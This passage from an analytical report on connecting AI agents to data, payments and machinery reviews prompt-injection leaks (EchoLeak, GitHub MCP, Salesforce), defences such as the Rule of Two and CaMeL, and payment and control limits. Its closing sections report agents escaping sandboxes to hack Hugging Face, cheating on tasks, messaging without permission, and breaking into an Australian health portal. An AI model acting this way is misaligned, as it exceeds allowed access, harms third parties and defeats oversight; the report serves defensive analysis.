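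Teleport's own results suggest that something like this happened. Organisations confident in their AI deployments had an incident rate of 72%, compared with 33% for the rest. InfoQ's *Teleport Report Finds Over-Privileged AI Systems Linked to Fourfold Rise* (2026) notes that the survey report does not explain this. Pitts suggests that confident organisations are more likely to have deployed complex AI systems that they have not yet secured. This explanation is plausible, but it could also account for much of the difference in incident rates between wide and narrow access. *Report Connects AI Security Confidence, Likelihood of Breach* describes a similar pattern in a survey by FusionAuth, another vendor, in which the organisations that felt best prepared had the most incidents.

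Incidents could also lead companies to report excessive access, rather than excessive access causing the incidents. After an incident, investigators look at what the AI system could reach and often find that it was too much, while a company that has had no incident may never check. The same person answered both questions, and someone who has just dealt with a breach is more likely to describe the access as excessive.

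Teleport calls access the most predictive factor it found, ahead of industry, maturity and confidence, but it published only simple comparisons of incident rates. It did not compare organisations with similar amounts of AI use or adjust for industry, although the incident rate was 84% in financial services and 40% in retail. Its chief executive, Ev Kontsevoy, concludes: "It's not the AI that's unsafe. It's the access we're giving it." He may well be right about access, but Teleport published no comparison of models, so its survey cannot support his claim about the AI itself.

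A company with many agents could run a much better test by narrowing permissions for a random half of them, counting harmful actions and unfinished tasks in both groups, and narrowing the rest later. Random choice would make the groups similar in their models, tasks and amount of use. If 10% of agents with wide access cause an incident during the trial, the company would need about 435 agents in each group to have a good chance of detecting a reduction to 5%. Few companies have that many agents doing comparable work, but several could pool their results, or a vendor could run the trial across its customers.

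## Which combinations of connections are dangerous together?

An organisation can keep each of an agent's permissions narrow and still create a dangerous combination. Suppose a company's assistant reads incoming email, searches company files and posts to the company's website. The mail team approved the first connection because the assistant only reads messages. The file owners approved the second because a search can't alter or send anything, and the web team approved the third because the site is public anyway. Each decision was sensible on its own, but a stranger can now email the assistant an instruction to find a confidential file and post its contents.

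Noyan's exposure score also misses the risks of combinations, because it adds up points for each permission separately. Checking every combination by hand soon becomes impractical, since 20 connections form 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on agent authorisation and name limits on combined authority as one of the two main remaining gaps.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

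A simpler method is to classify each connection by what it contributes to an attack. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content (any text or image that an attacker could control), and a way to send data out. An attacker can use prompt injection to steal data from an agent that has all three. Ways to send data out are easy to overlook. For example, a tool that loads an image or offers the user a link can pass data to an outsider in the web address.

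Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea by allowing an agent at most two of three properties within a session, which lasts until somebody clears the text the model is working from. An agent has property A if it processes untrustworthy input, B if it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and C if it can change state (for example, by altering a record or setting) or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent's actions need a person's approval or another reliable check.

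| Properties | Under the Rule of Two | Meta's example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or none | Permitted | None given | Mistakes within that access |
| A and B | Permitted | A travel assistant that asks before booking or paying | Planted text misleads the user |
| A and C | Permitted | A web researcher in a sandbox without private data | Planted text makes the agent post or change something |
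| B and C | Permitted | A coding agent that reads only trusted sources | The agent deletes live data by mistake |
| A, B and C | Only with approval or a similar check | An email assistant that reads strangers' messages and replies | The approver misses a harmful action |

The two rules give different results for an agent that reads outsiders' email and can alter customer records but cannot send anything out. Willison's rule does not cover this agent because it lacks the third part of the trifecta, but the agent has all three of Meta's properties. Willison welcomed the addition of changing state, but he objected to treating A and C as a safe pair, because a stranger's text can cause damage through an agent that has no private data.

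Neither rule covers accidents. Meta's coding agent, which has properties B and C, resembles the agents that deleted the databases at PocketOS and Replit. Meta says that the Rule of Two does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or replace least privilege. A company could therefore follow the rule and still be exposed to most of the real harm in Wang and colleagues' catalogue, which involved no attacker.

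### An assistant with three connections

In the opening example, a single connection, the mailbox, gives the assistant two of the properties, because it contains both strangers' messages and private correspondence.

| Connections | Properties | Under the Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Email only | A, B | Permitted |
| Email and file search | A, B | Permitted |
| File search and posting | B, C | Permitted if outsiders wrote none of the files |
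| Email and posting | A, B, C | Needs approval |
| All three | A, B, C | Needs approval |

Removing the file search would therefore limit how much could leak but would not prevent a leak. The files can also expose the agent to untrusted content, since people outside the organisation write some of them, such as suppliers' contracts and applicants' CVs.

The company could instead restrict the assistant to email from trusted senders, although a colleague may forward a stranger's message. It could also have an employee approve every post. Removing the assistant's access to private data would satisfy the rule too, but the assistant would be of little use if it couldn't read email.

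### Two leaks that researchers demonstrated

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) uses public accounts to describe the weakness of that name in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Copilot could read email from outsiders and the internal files its user could open. It could not send email by itself, so a list of its tools would have shown no obvious way for data to leave. But the window that displayed its answers loaded images automatically, and the image requests could carry data to an outside server. An outsider could send an employee one email and obtain confidential information when the employee later asked Copilot a question, even if the employee never clicked on anything.

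Researchers at Aim Security got past Microsoft's filter for planted instructions, its filter for links and its list of approved addresses. They reported the problem in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, a month before the details became public.

In the GitHub leak that Parkinson and colleagues cite, GitHub's MCP server alone supplied the whole combination. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) disclosed that a stranger could exploit the weakness by filing an issue in a public repository. Through the server, the agent could read the issue, read the private repositories and create a public pull request. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, the researchers considered this a problem of architecture rather than a flaw in the server's code.

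The combination is harder for GitHub to fix for everyone because each operation has a legitimate use. In August 2025, GitHub began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories for passwords, keys and other secrets. The scan could stop a key from leaking but would probably miss a private business plan. A token restricted to one repository would have prevented the combination.

Both weaknesses have been demonstrated, but neither is known to have caused harm. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* calls the GitHub attack a proof of concept, and Microsoft said it knew of no attack on customers through EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit because it worked on a product in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability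 Database rated it at 7.5. These scores estimate how serious an attack could be, not how often attacks happen.

The lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring, since leaks are easy to miss. The same analysis describes ShadowLeak, a similar weakness in ChatGPT's research agent that let data leave from the service's own computers, where a customer's monitoring could have missed it.

### Combinations that form over time

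An agent can lose a permission but keep the information it gained while it had it. Suppose an assistant reads a salary file at ten o'clock, loses access to the files at eleven and gains access to the web at noon. It never holds both permissions at once, but the salaries are still in the text it is working from. An instruction planted in a web page could lead it to send the salaries out.

Parkinson and colleagues therefore attach the dangerous properties to the session. In their proposed system, a session keeps every property it has acquired until somebody discards the agent's context, and any agents it starts inherit those properties. Extra access costs 1.5 times the normal price when the session has one of Meta's three properties and three times when it has two. The system does not let a session acquire all three.

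Meta's rule is more flexible, allowing an agent to browse the web and then read internal data, provided it permanently loses the ability to communicate before reading that data. Its earlier messages cannot contain data it had not yet read. Parkinson and colleagues' system would block this sequence, which prevents some safe work but simplifies enforcement, because the system does not need to track the order of events. Both approaches fail if the agent saves private data or a planted instruction to long-term memory and loads it into the next session.

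### Combinations spread across agents

A company can also split the dangerous combination among several agents without noticing. One agent might summarise outsiders' email into a shared folder, a second might add details from company files, and a third might publish the result. Someone reviewing each agent separately would find no more than two of Meta's properties in any of them.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such chains. Two agents "meet" if one can write to something the other reads, or if they can message each other directly. The method then measures how far apart their permissions lie in the organisation:

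Distance = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

Here *D* is the depth, in the organisation's hierarchy, of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and *F* is a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. In Parisel's example, Finance and Engineering are both parts of Operations, which is one level below the top, so *D* is 1. With a sensitivity factor of 1.75, the distance between them is about 0.22. Two resources inside the same finance team have a distance of about 0.014.

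The method draws an arrow from one agent to another if the two meet and the largest distance between the relevant permissions reaches a chosen threshold. It then counts each agent as having its own permissions plus those of every agent it can reach by following arrows. This total is deliberately pessimistic, because an agent can influence another without controlling it.

In one of Parisel's cases, one agent requests a release and supplies the evidence for it, and a second agent reads the evidence and decides whether to approve the release. Both agents stay within the limit on individual authority, but the method still flags the pair because the requester can influence its approver.

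Because of the threshold, the method can miss the same problem at a smaller scale. If both agents had permissions only within one finance team, the distance would be too small for an arrow, even if the requester was misleading its approver. Parisel presents the method as a way to choose what to review and illustrates it with an invented company, so its rate of false alarms is unknown. The method also does not record which resources outsiders can write to. A company looking for the trifecta would have to add that information and then combine the properties of all the agents along each chain.

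### Connections that change after approval

Even a careful review covers only the connections that exist at the time of the review. *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, a collection by Willison, includes a September 2025 case at Salesforce, whose software stores companies' customer records. Strangers could submit text through a web form, Salesforce's agent could read sales contacts, and the display could load images from approved addresses. One approved address belonged to a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered the domain and showed that contact data could reach their server, even though the approved list had not changed. Salesforce then corrected the list and restricted the links its agent could produce.

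A third-party tool can become dangerous in the same way. When a read-only connector gains a write action, as in OpenAI's example, every agent that uses it then has property C, and some of those agents may already have A and B. The organisation assessed the connection once, before that combination existed.

Tying approval to a fingerprint of the tool's description, as in the ROGUE-AI test, would catch a change to the description, but not a supplier changing only the code behind it. An organisation can avoid that risk by running its own fixed copy of the tool, but it then has to install security fixes itself. If the supplier hosts the tool, the organisation cannot freeze the code and has more reason to limit the data the tool receives and to repeat the review.

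### CaMeL's separation of control from data

Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) proposed a different approach, CaMeL, which lets an agent have all three properties but controls how information moves between them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One model sees the user's request but not the untrusted material, and writes a program that sets out the steps. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and returns results such as a summary. Separate software runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and can check each tool call against a policy.

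Suppose a user asks for a summary of some meeting notes to be sent to a colleague. Text planted in the notes can distort the summary, but it cannot add a second email to the program. It might still change a value the program uses. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives the example of an altered recipient address. CaMeL therefore also needs policies on where data may go.

CaMeL's protection can fail when agents that each use it are connected. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested three such agents: one read a database, one coordinated the work and one sent messages. The coordinator included a summary of the database in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction, including text that an attacker had planted in the database. Their extended version, multi-CaMeL, passes such data separately, so the model that plans the messaging agent's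 steps never reads it.

They then tested ordinary CaMeL and multi-CaMeL on office tasks divided among several agents. The attack figures in the table are for agents without CaMeL. Ordinary CaMeL reduced them to at most 0.5%, and multi-CaMeL to zero.

| Model | Successful attacks without CaMeL | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
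| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |

The completion figures for Claude Fable 5 exclude the 52 of 97 tasks that it refused even when there was no attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the drop in completion modest for the strongest models. That seems fair for Claude Fable 5 on this benchmark, but GPT-5.5 lost about 21 percentage points. On a second benchmark, of industrial maintenance tasks, Claude Fable 5 lost about 20 points and GPT-5.5 lost 8.

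These tests did not use CaMeL's policies on where data may go, which reduce task completion further. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 tasks with these policies switched on, while an alternative design completed roughly twice as many. Task completion also depends heavily on the details of the policy. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), agents completed 33.2% of harmless tasks under a policy that blocked consequential actions once untrusted content was in the agent's context. They completed 62.5% under a policy based on where the data came from, and 83.7% with the benchmark's built-in defence alone.

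Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined occurred because CaMeL has to plan before it sees the data. It cannot plan for a request to do whatever an email lists, as in Shi and colleagues' example. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) cites a result of 0% for CaMeL on a benchmark of tasks whose later steps go beyond the first request. The paper's own system, GAAP, can revise its plan as it works. GAAP's structure caused failures in only about 4% of tasks, though the test assumed a user who approved every disclosure.

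### When an assistant needs all three properties

Many useful assistants need all three properties. A customer service agent has to read strangers' messages, look up their orders and reply. Meta accepts that some popular uses do not fit its rule well, such as background work where asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective.

A company can narrow one of these properties without removing it. For example, it could let the customer service agent look up only the orders of the verified customer who wrote, and reply only to that customer. The agent would still read untrusted text, handle private data and send messages, but a planted instruction could not make it send one customer's data to another. This works when the software can tell whose data is whose, but is much harder for an assistant that searches all of a company's documents.

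Requiring approval is a weaker safeguard, since people approve nearly every prompt and miss most dangerous commands. Restricting how data can leave is often more practical. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, available since June 2026, limits outbound requests. Planted text can still distort ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI's security chief says the mode reduces functionality and is not meant for everyone.

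A deployer might also rely on a model that resists planted instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts on 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The attackers could see the full conversation, which real attackers usually cannot. Newer products have done better. In a July 2026 test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in Claude Code's auto mode, and OpenAI reports a similar improvement for GPT-6 Astra.

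A low attack success rate gives less protection against an attacker who can keep trying. At 0.5% per attempt, 200 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. A test with no successes in 720 independent attempts would still be compatible with a true rate of about 0.4%. Attackers also adapt. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes a study in which researchers broke 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Those defences are older than the latest models, so the study does not predict how the latest models would do, but it gives good reason to distrust tests that use a fixed set of attacks.

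Better models weaken the case for the strictest designs. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, multi-CaMeL stopped GPT-5.5 from completing about a fifth of the tasks and prevented no attacks, because none had succeeded without it. Meta also intends its rule to apply only until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

How much a restriction is still worth depends on what an attacker could take. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year on a company's assistant and one in 10,000 succeeds. Blocking the assistant from sending data outside the company would prevent every leak, but would cost $50,000 a year in lost work. That is worthwhile if a leak would cost $5 million, because the expected loss without the restriction is $500,000 a year. If a leak would cost only $100,000, the expected loss is $10,000 a year, and the company would do better to rely on the model to resist attacks.

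## What changes when the agent can pay or move machinery?

Bank accounts and industrial controllers are in one respect easier to restrict than mailboxes. Payment amounts and machine settings are numbers, so ordinary software can compare them with a limit without judging what the agent was trying to do. A company can decide in advance the most money an agent may send or the highest temperature it may set, but it can only estimate what a leak of its files would cost.

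Mistakes are harder to put right when an agent can pay or move machinery. PocketOS got its database back because its hosting company had kept a copy, but a backup can't undo an injury or recover money the recipient has already spent. More of the harm may also fall on people who had no say in connecting the agent, such as those living near a chemical plant. A company that would bear only part of the loss has less reason to prevent it.

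A good first test of whether to let an agent take an action is therefore whether anyone can reverse it. This often depends on how quickly someone acts. A bank may be able to stop a transfer before it settles, and an operator can correct a cooling setting before the equipment overheats. If somebody will reliably notice a mistake and intervene before the harm becomes permanent, the agent can reasonably act alone. Otherwise, the deployer should limit the harm to an amount that everyone affected could tolerate, require approval for each action, or leave the system unconnected. Incident records offer little help with this test, because Kumar and colleagues found that they contained too little information about reversibility to analyse.

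### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

In February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away cryptocurrency worth several hundred thousand dollars on paper. Its owner, the software developer Nik Pash, described the incident in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash. Pash had kept the agent away from money and other people for weeks, but then got bored and gave it a wallet containing $50,000, an account on the social network X and access to trading services.

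Strangers created a cryptocurrency token in the agent's name and sent 5% of the supply to its wallet. The agent made a habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of these tokens and sending them to people on X who asked for money. Then its session crashed because the name in one tool call exceeded the model provider's 200-character limit, and Pash had to start a new one. The agent read its old conversations and resumed the habit, but it no longer had a record of the roughly 52 million tokens already in the wallet.

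Somebody then asked the agent for 4 SOL, another cryptocurrency, worth about $320, to treat a sick uncle. The agent bought about $300 worth of tokens and checked its balance only afterwards. It mistook the whole balance for the tokens it had just bought and sent everything.

BlockEden.xyz's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* (2026) also gives a different explanation, that the agent confused 52,439 tokens with 52.4 million. Pash's account fits the facts better because the agent sent its entire balance, an amount that a misplaced decimal point would have matched only by coincidence.

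ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, valued the tokens at about $250,000, while COIN360, which tracks cryptocurrency prices, valued them at $441,780. The number of tokens was the same, so the difference must come from the price per token, which was about $0.0048 for the lower figure and $0.0084 for the higher. COIN360 reports that the price later rose from $0.0038 to $0.011, a range that includes both. Pash writes that within an hour the token's total value recovered to more than it had been before the transfer, which implies that it first fell. The higher figure may date from before the fall and the lower one from during it, but this is a guess.

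According to DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens*, the recipient got only about $40,000 for the tokens, far less than either figure, because there were too few buyers. Pash had personally paid for almost none of the tokens, so most of what was lost was a windfall.

OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) notes that blockchain transactions are final, so nobody could reverse the transfer. A limit of $500 per transfer would have allowed the usual gifts and blocked this one. A list of approved recipients would not have worked, because the agent regularly paid strangers. When other people added tokens to the wallet, the agent could spend more than the $50,000 that may have looked like the limit on Pash's losses. Pash could have restored that limit by automatically moving anything above a set balance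 to a wallet the agent could not use.

A more careful model might also have checked the balance before buying. Wang and colleagues recreated what was evidently this transfer, and the newer models avoided the mistake. This is modest evidence that a better model would have prevented the loss.

### What caps, lists and delays can guarantee

Suppose a company's agent pays suppliers from an account holding $500,000 and can send one payment a minute. In the worst case, every payment is wrong, nobody notices until the end of the seventh day, and the company recovers none of the money sent.

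| Limits on the agent (invented example) | Most the company can lose in seven days |
|---|---|
| None | $500,000, in a single payment |
| $2,000 per payment | $500,000, in 250 payments |
| $2,000 per payment and $10,000 per day | $70,000 |
| The same caps, with a two-day delay before money leaves | $50,000 |

The cap on each payment does not limit the total, since the agent could empty the account in just over four hours. It does limit the damage from a single slip, such as a misplaced decimal point or a misread balance. The daily cap limits the damage from a long series of mistakes. With the delay, the company can still cancel the payments that the agent ordered on the sixth and seventh days. In general:

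Maximum loss = *D* × max(0, *n* − *d*)

Here *D* is the daily cap, *n* is the number of days before somebody notices, and *d* is the delay in days. The company loses nothing if somebody notices by the end of the second day, but the delay only postpones the loss if nobody ever looks at the queue.

The formula has no term for the model's behaviour, so the limit holds however badly the model behaves. But the bank or payment service has to enforce the caps on every credential the agent can reach, and the agent must not be able to change them. The daily cap also has to cover all recipients together. Dakota, a payments company, lets customers give an agent a separate budget for each recipient. With a $10,000 budget for each of 20 recipients, an agent could spend $200,000, so Dakota requires an overall ceiling whenever a customer adds a recipient.

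A list of approved recipients mainly affects how much of a wrong payment the company can get back. A regular supplier who is paid twice will probably return the second payment or deduct it from the next invoice, whereas a thief will not.

Under these limits, an employee has to handle every invoice above $2,000, and an urgent payment may arrive too late. The caps also don't prevent the agent from missing payments, which may hurt an unpaid supplier more than the company.

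The model still affects how often the worst case happens. A loss of $50,000 once in ten years averages $5,000 a year, but the same loss every month comes to $600,000 a year. Caps are most valuable to a company that doesn't know which to expect, because it can work out the maximum loss without knowing how often the model makes mistakes.

### Google's signed mandates

A shop or card company that receives an order from an agent cannot easily tell whether the customer authorised it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this with mandates, which are digitally signed records of what an agent may buy and what it may pay. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a Checkout Mandate proves to the shop that the agent may make a particular purchase, and a Payment Mandate proves to the companies handling the money that the agent may pay for it.

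If the customer is present, they approve the finished purchase on a screen that no language model controls. If they are absent, they sign an "open" mandate beforehand that sets limits. The agent later signs a "closed" mandate for one purchase, and the merchant and payment companies check it against those limits. AP2 requires them to run this check with ordinary code that always gives the same answer for the same input, even if they use language models for other work.

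AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the possible limits on an agent's payments, including the size of each payment, a total budget, the permitted recipients, how often the agent may pay, and the dates on which it may pay. In one example, the customer allows up to $200 at a single merchant, with permission expiring after an hour, and the agent pays $199. To enforce a total budget, the company checking the mandate must keep a running total, because the agent's earlier spending cannot be worked out from a single payment. A customer could create a delay by setting a later start date, but somebody would still have to look for mistakes before then.

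Even a simple limit can fail if two programs read it in different units. AP2 defines the cap on each payment as a whole number of cents, but the example beside the definition is 100.50, which looks like dollars. A program that used the wrong unit would set the cap 100 times too high or too low.

A valid mandate does not prove that the agent bought what the customer wanted. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) points out that product descriptions and messages from other agents influence the purchase before anybody signs it. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) found that a seller's product description could steer an agent towards a more expensive item while every signature remained valid. Some models resisted this much better than others, so the choice of model still matters.

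AP2's designers expected such manipulation. Their security document, quoted by Louck and colleagues, states that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and that the protocol relies on the limits to contain the damage. But the limits protect customers only if somebody sets them, and one of AP2's sample agents sets none. The customer still has to approve that agent's purchases on screen, though people who approve nearly every prompt may not read each one closely.

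Evidence from real use is missing. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own. The rules may also change, because Google has given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops sign-in standards. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* dates the announcement to 28 April 2026. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments working group. Their involvement should help adoption, but it does not show that mandates reduce losses.

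### When to connect AI to control equipment

The US agency CISA wrote the main official advice on machinery, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), with Australia's cyber agency and seven others. Operational technology means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment in places such as dams and water treatment plants. The advice is voluntary and, like the Five Eyes guidance on agents, relies on established practice rather than measured results.

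CISA and its partners want operators to ask first whether an established technology would do the job without AI. They give the hypothetical example of a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead and is meant to cut downtime by a quarter. They warn that staff might replace parts too early, which is expensive but not dangerous. The system does not control the generator, so a person has to act on its predictions.

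Even an AI that only gives advice needs data from the plant. The agencies prefer that the plant send the data out, so that the AI has no standing access to the control network. An attacker who took over the AI could then give staff bad advice but could not use that connection to reach the machines. This is stronger than giving the AI a read-only credential, because the protection depends on how the network is built.

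The agencies advise limiting how far AI can change settings without a person involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them and the AI may respond too slowly for the equipment. They say operators should decide in advance when to return to conventional automation or manual control, and should be able to switch off AI features that vendors have built into their equipment. Staff should also practise working without the AI, since an override is of little use if they have forgotten how to run the plant by hand, and should check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor.

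The guidance says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment. It has no explicit rule that safety systems must be separate from AI, but the case for separation is strong. An emergency shutdown is meant for times when the normal controls are wrong. If the same model sets the pressure in a tank and decides when that pressure is dangerous, a single mistake can make both the setting and the safety check wrong. A separate shutdown system that the model cannot alter would still work, just as a bank can still enforce a daily cap after a payment agent has gone wrong.

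### How Google automated its cooling

Google's data centres are an earlier example of how an organisation can move from taking an AI system's advice to giving it direct control. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended ways to save energy when cooling data centres. Staff reviewed each recommendation and carried it out themselves. They found this took too much effort and asked whether the system could make the changes directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a version that made the changes itself.

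Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system discarded any action it was not confident about and checked the rest against limits set by the staff. It then sent its chosen action to the data centre, where a local controller checked it against separate limits before carrying it out. Staff could switch from AI control to the conventional rules at any time. If the AI broke a safety limit, the system switched automatically to a neutral state.

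Cooling efficiency was 12% better than the historical level when direct control began and about 30% better nine months later. Google kept the AI within a narrower range of settings than it might have used, accepting smaller savings in return for more safety. Gamble and Gao do not report how often the local controller rejected an instruction, so their account cannot show whether the local limits prevented harm or the model rarely sent instructions that broke them. The account also comes from the companies that built the system.

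AI has since spread to other control equipment. CISA and its partners report that some modern controllers run small predictive models for tasks such as balancing loads and spotting unusual readings. Vendors also sell devices with AI built in, some of which need an internet connection to work. Language models are more common on business networks, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

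### How far the lessons from software agents carry over

Limits outside the model may work better for money and machinery than for software. In the ROGUE-AI tests, attackers often got past checks that recognised only one form of a forbidden action. A controller that rejects any temperature above 80 degrees doesn't have this weakness, because it checks the final number however the agent arrived at it. But several permitted actions can still be dangerous together. An agent might open one valve and close another, each within its own limits, and burst the pipe between them. Engineers have to anticipate such combinations when they set the limits. Similarly, a company has to cap total spending as well as each payment.

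Blocking an action is also less likely to be safe. When a database rejects a deletion, the data stays as it was, but when a controller rejects an instruction to increase cooling, the equipment may overheat. Engineers therefore have to decide what the machine should do after an instruction is rejected, as Google did with its neutral state and conventional rules. Blocking a payment can sometimes cause harm too. For example, blocking a payroll run protects the company's money but leaves its employees unpaid.

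A deployer also can't cheaply make an exact copy of a factory for the agent to work on. CISA and its partners recommend starting with simulations and test equipment, and moving to the live plant only after enough testing. These tests can reveal many mistakes, but a simulation includes only the hazards its builders thought of.

The available records are weak evidence of how often autonomous machines cause harm. Of the Agent Incident Registry's 44 records of physical machines that do not use generative AI, 43 involve realised harm. The registry does not count jobs that went well, so this 98% is not a failure rate. If the machines had completed 10 million jobs between them, 43 harmful failures would be a rate of 0.00043%, but if they had completed 10,000, the rate would be 0.43%.

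None of these sources measures how often a language-model agent makes harmful choices when it controls equipment. The registry's 44 machines and Google's cooling system used other kinds of AI. The ROGUE-AI rebuilds did not involve real equipment, so the harm rates they found could be too high or too low for machinery. An agent might be more careful with a furnace than with a database, or it might not realise what a sensor reading means. Agents in the rebuilds often missed hazards that a tool had described in plain words, and a bare number from a pressure gauge gives them less information. Without better evidence, a company that connects a language-model agent to machinery should assume the agent will eventually send the worst instruction the controller accepts, and should set the controller's limits accordingly.

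## When do agents reach systems that nobody meant to connect?

Limits on a bank account or a machine controller work only if the agent can't get around them. The same is true of every other integration decision. Leaving a system unconnected, for example, protects it only if the agent doesn't get into it another way. In 2026, agents repeatedly acted on systems that nobody had connected them to. This is the most serious objection to treating integration decisions as the main way to reduce risk.

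An agent can exceed its intended access because somebody has left a credential within its reach, such as a saved sign-in or the token that the agent at PocketOS found. Using the credential takes little skill, and an organisation can prevent this by finding and deleting it. The boundary may also be weak because the software that enforces it has a flaw or somebody chose the wrong setting, in which case the organisation has to repair it or put a second barrier behind it. Finally, the model may tend to work around obstacles when it should stop and ask. This tendency does little harm if every boundary holds and no credentials are within reach, but only the model's developer can do much to remove it.

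Two of these problems can combine in an ordinary task. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) describes a news report about an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which its user had not approved and the assistant could not undo. The assistant made changes that the gym's rules forbade, and the booking system apparently accepted them.

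### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. In each task, an agent has to exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access, and OpenAI intended them to work separately. However, the sandboxes were connected to an internal service for installing software packages, and that service could reach the internet. OpenAI had also turned off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the models' maximum ability.

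According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got onto the internet through previously unknown flaws in the package service. They ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters and took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

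Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026) examined the agents' records for METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most of them never used the board.

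OpenAI first said the agents were trying to obtain test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Many had already obtained a correct flag by cheating and believed the scorer would check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

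OpenAI attributes the incident to four kinds of misbehaviour by the models (cheating on tasks, persisting when a task seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting other agents' goals) and to missing safeguards. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in this evaluation. It says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

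However, an alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July, OpenAI removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the package service. Its timeline lists the rebuild and the agents regaining internet access on the same day. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to discover that its own models were responsible.

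The independent investigation supports OpenAI's account of what the agents did. OpenAI's claims about safeguards and the question of how the behaviour arose in training were outside the agreed scope. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They found no sign that it lied to them, but say they might not have noticed if it had.

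### The Australian health portal

Another OpenAI case became public in September, although the access took place in June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health scheme Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records, personal information or credentials.

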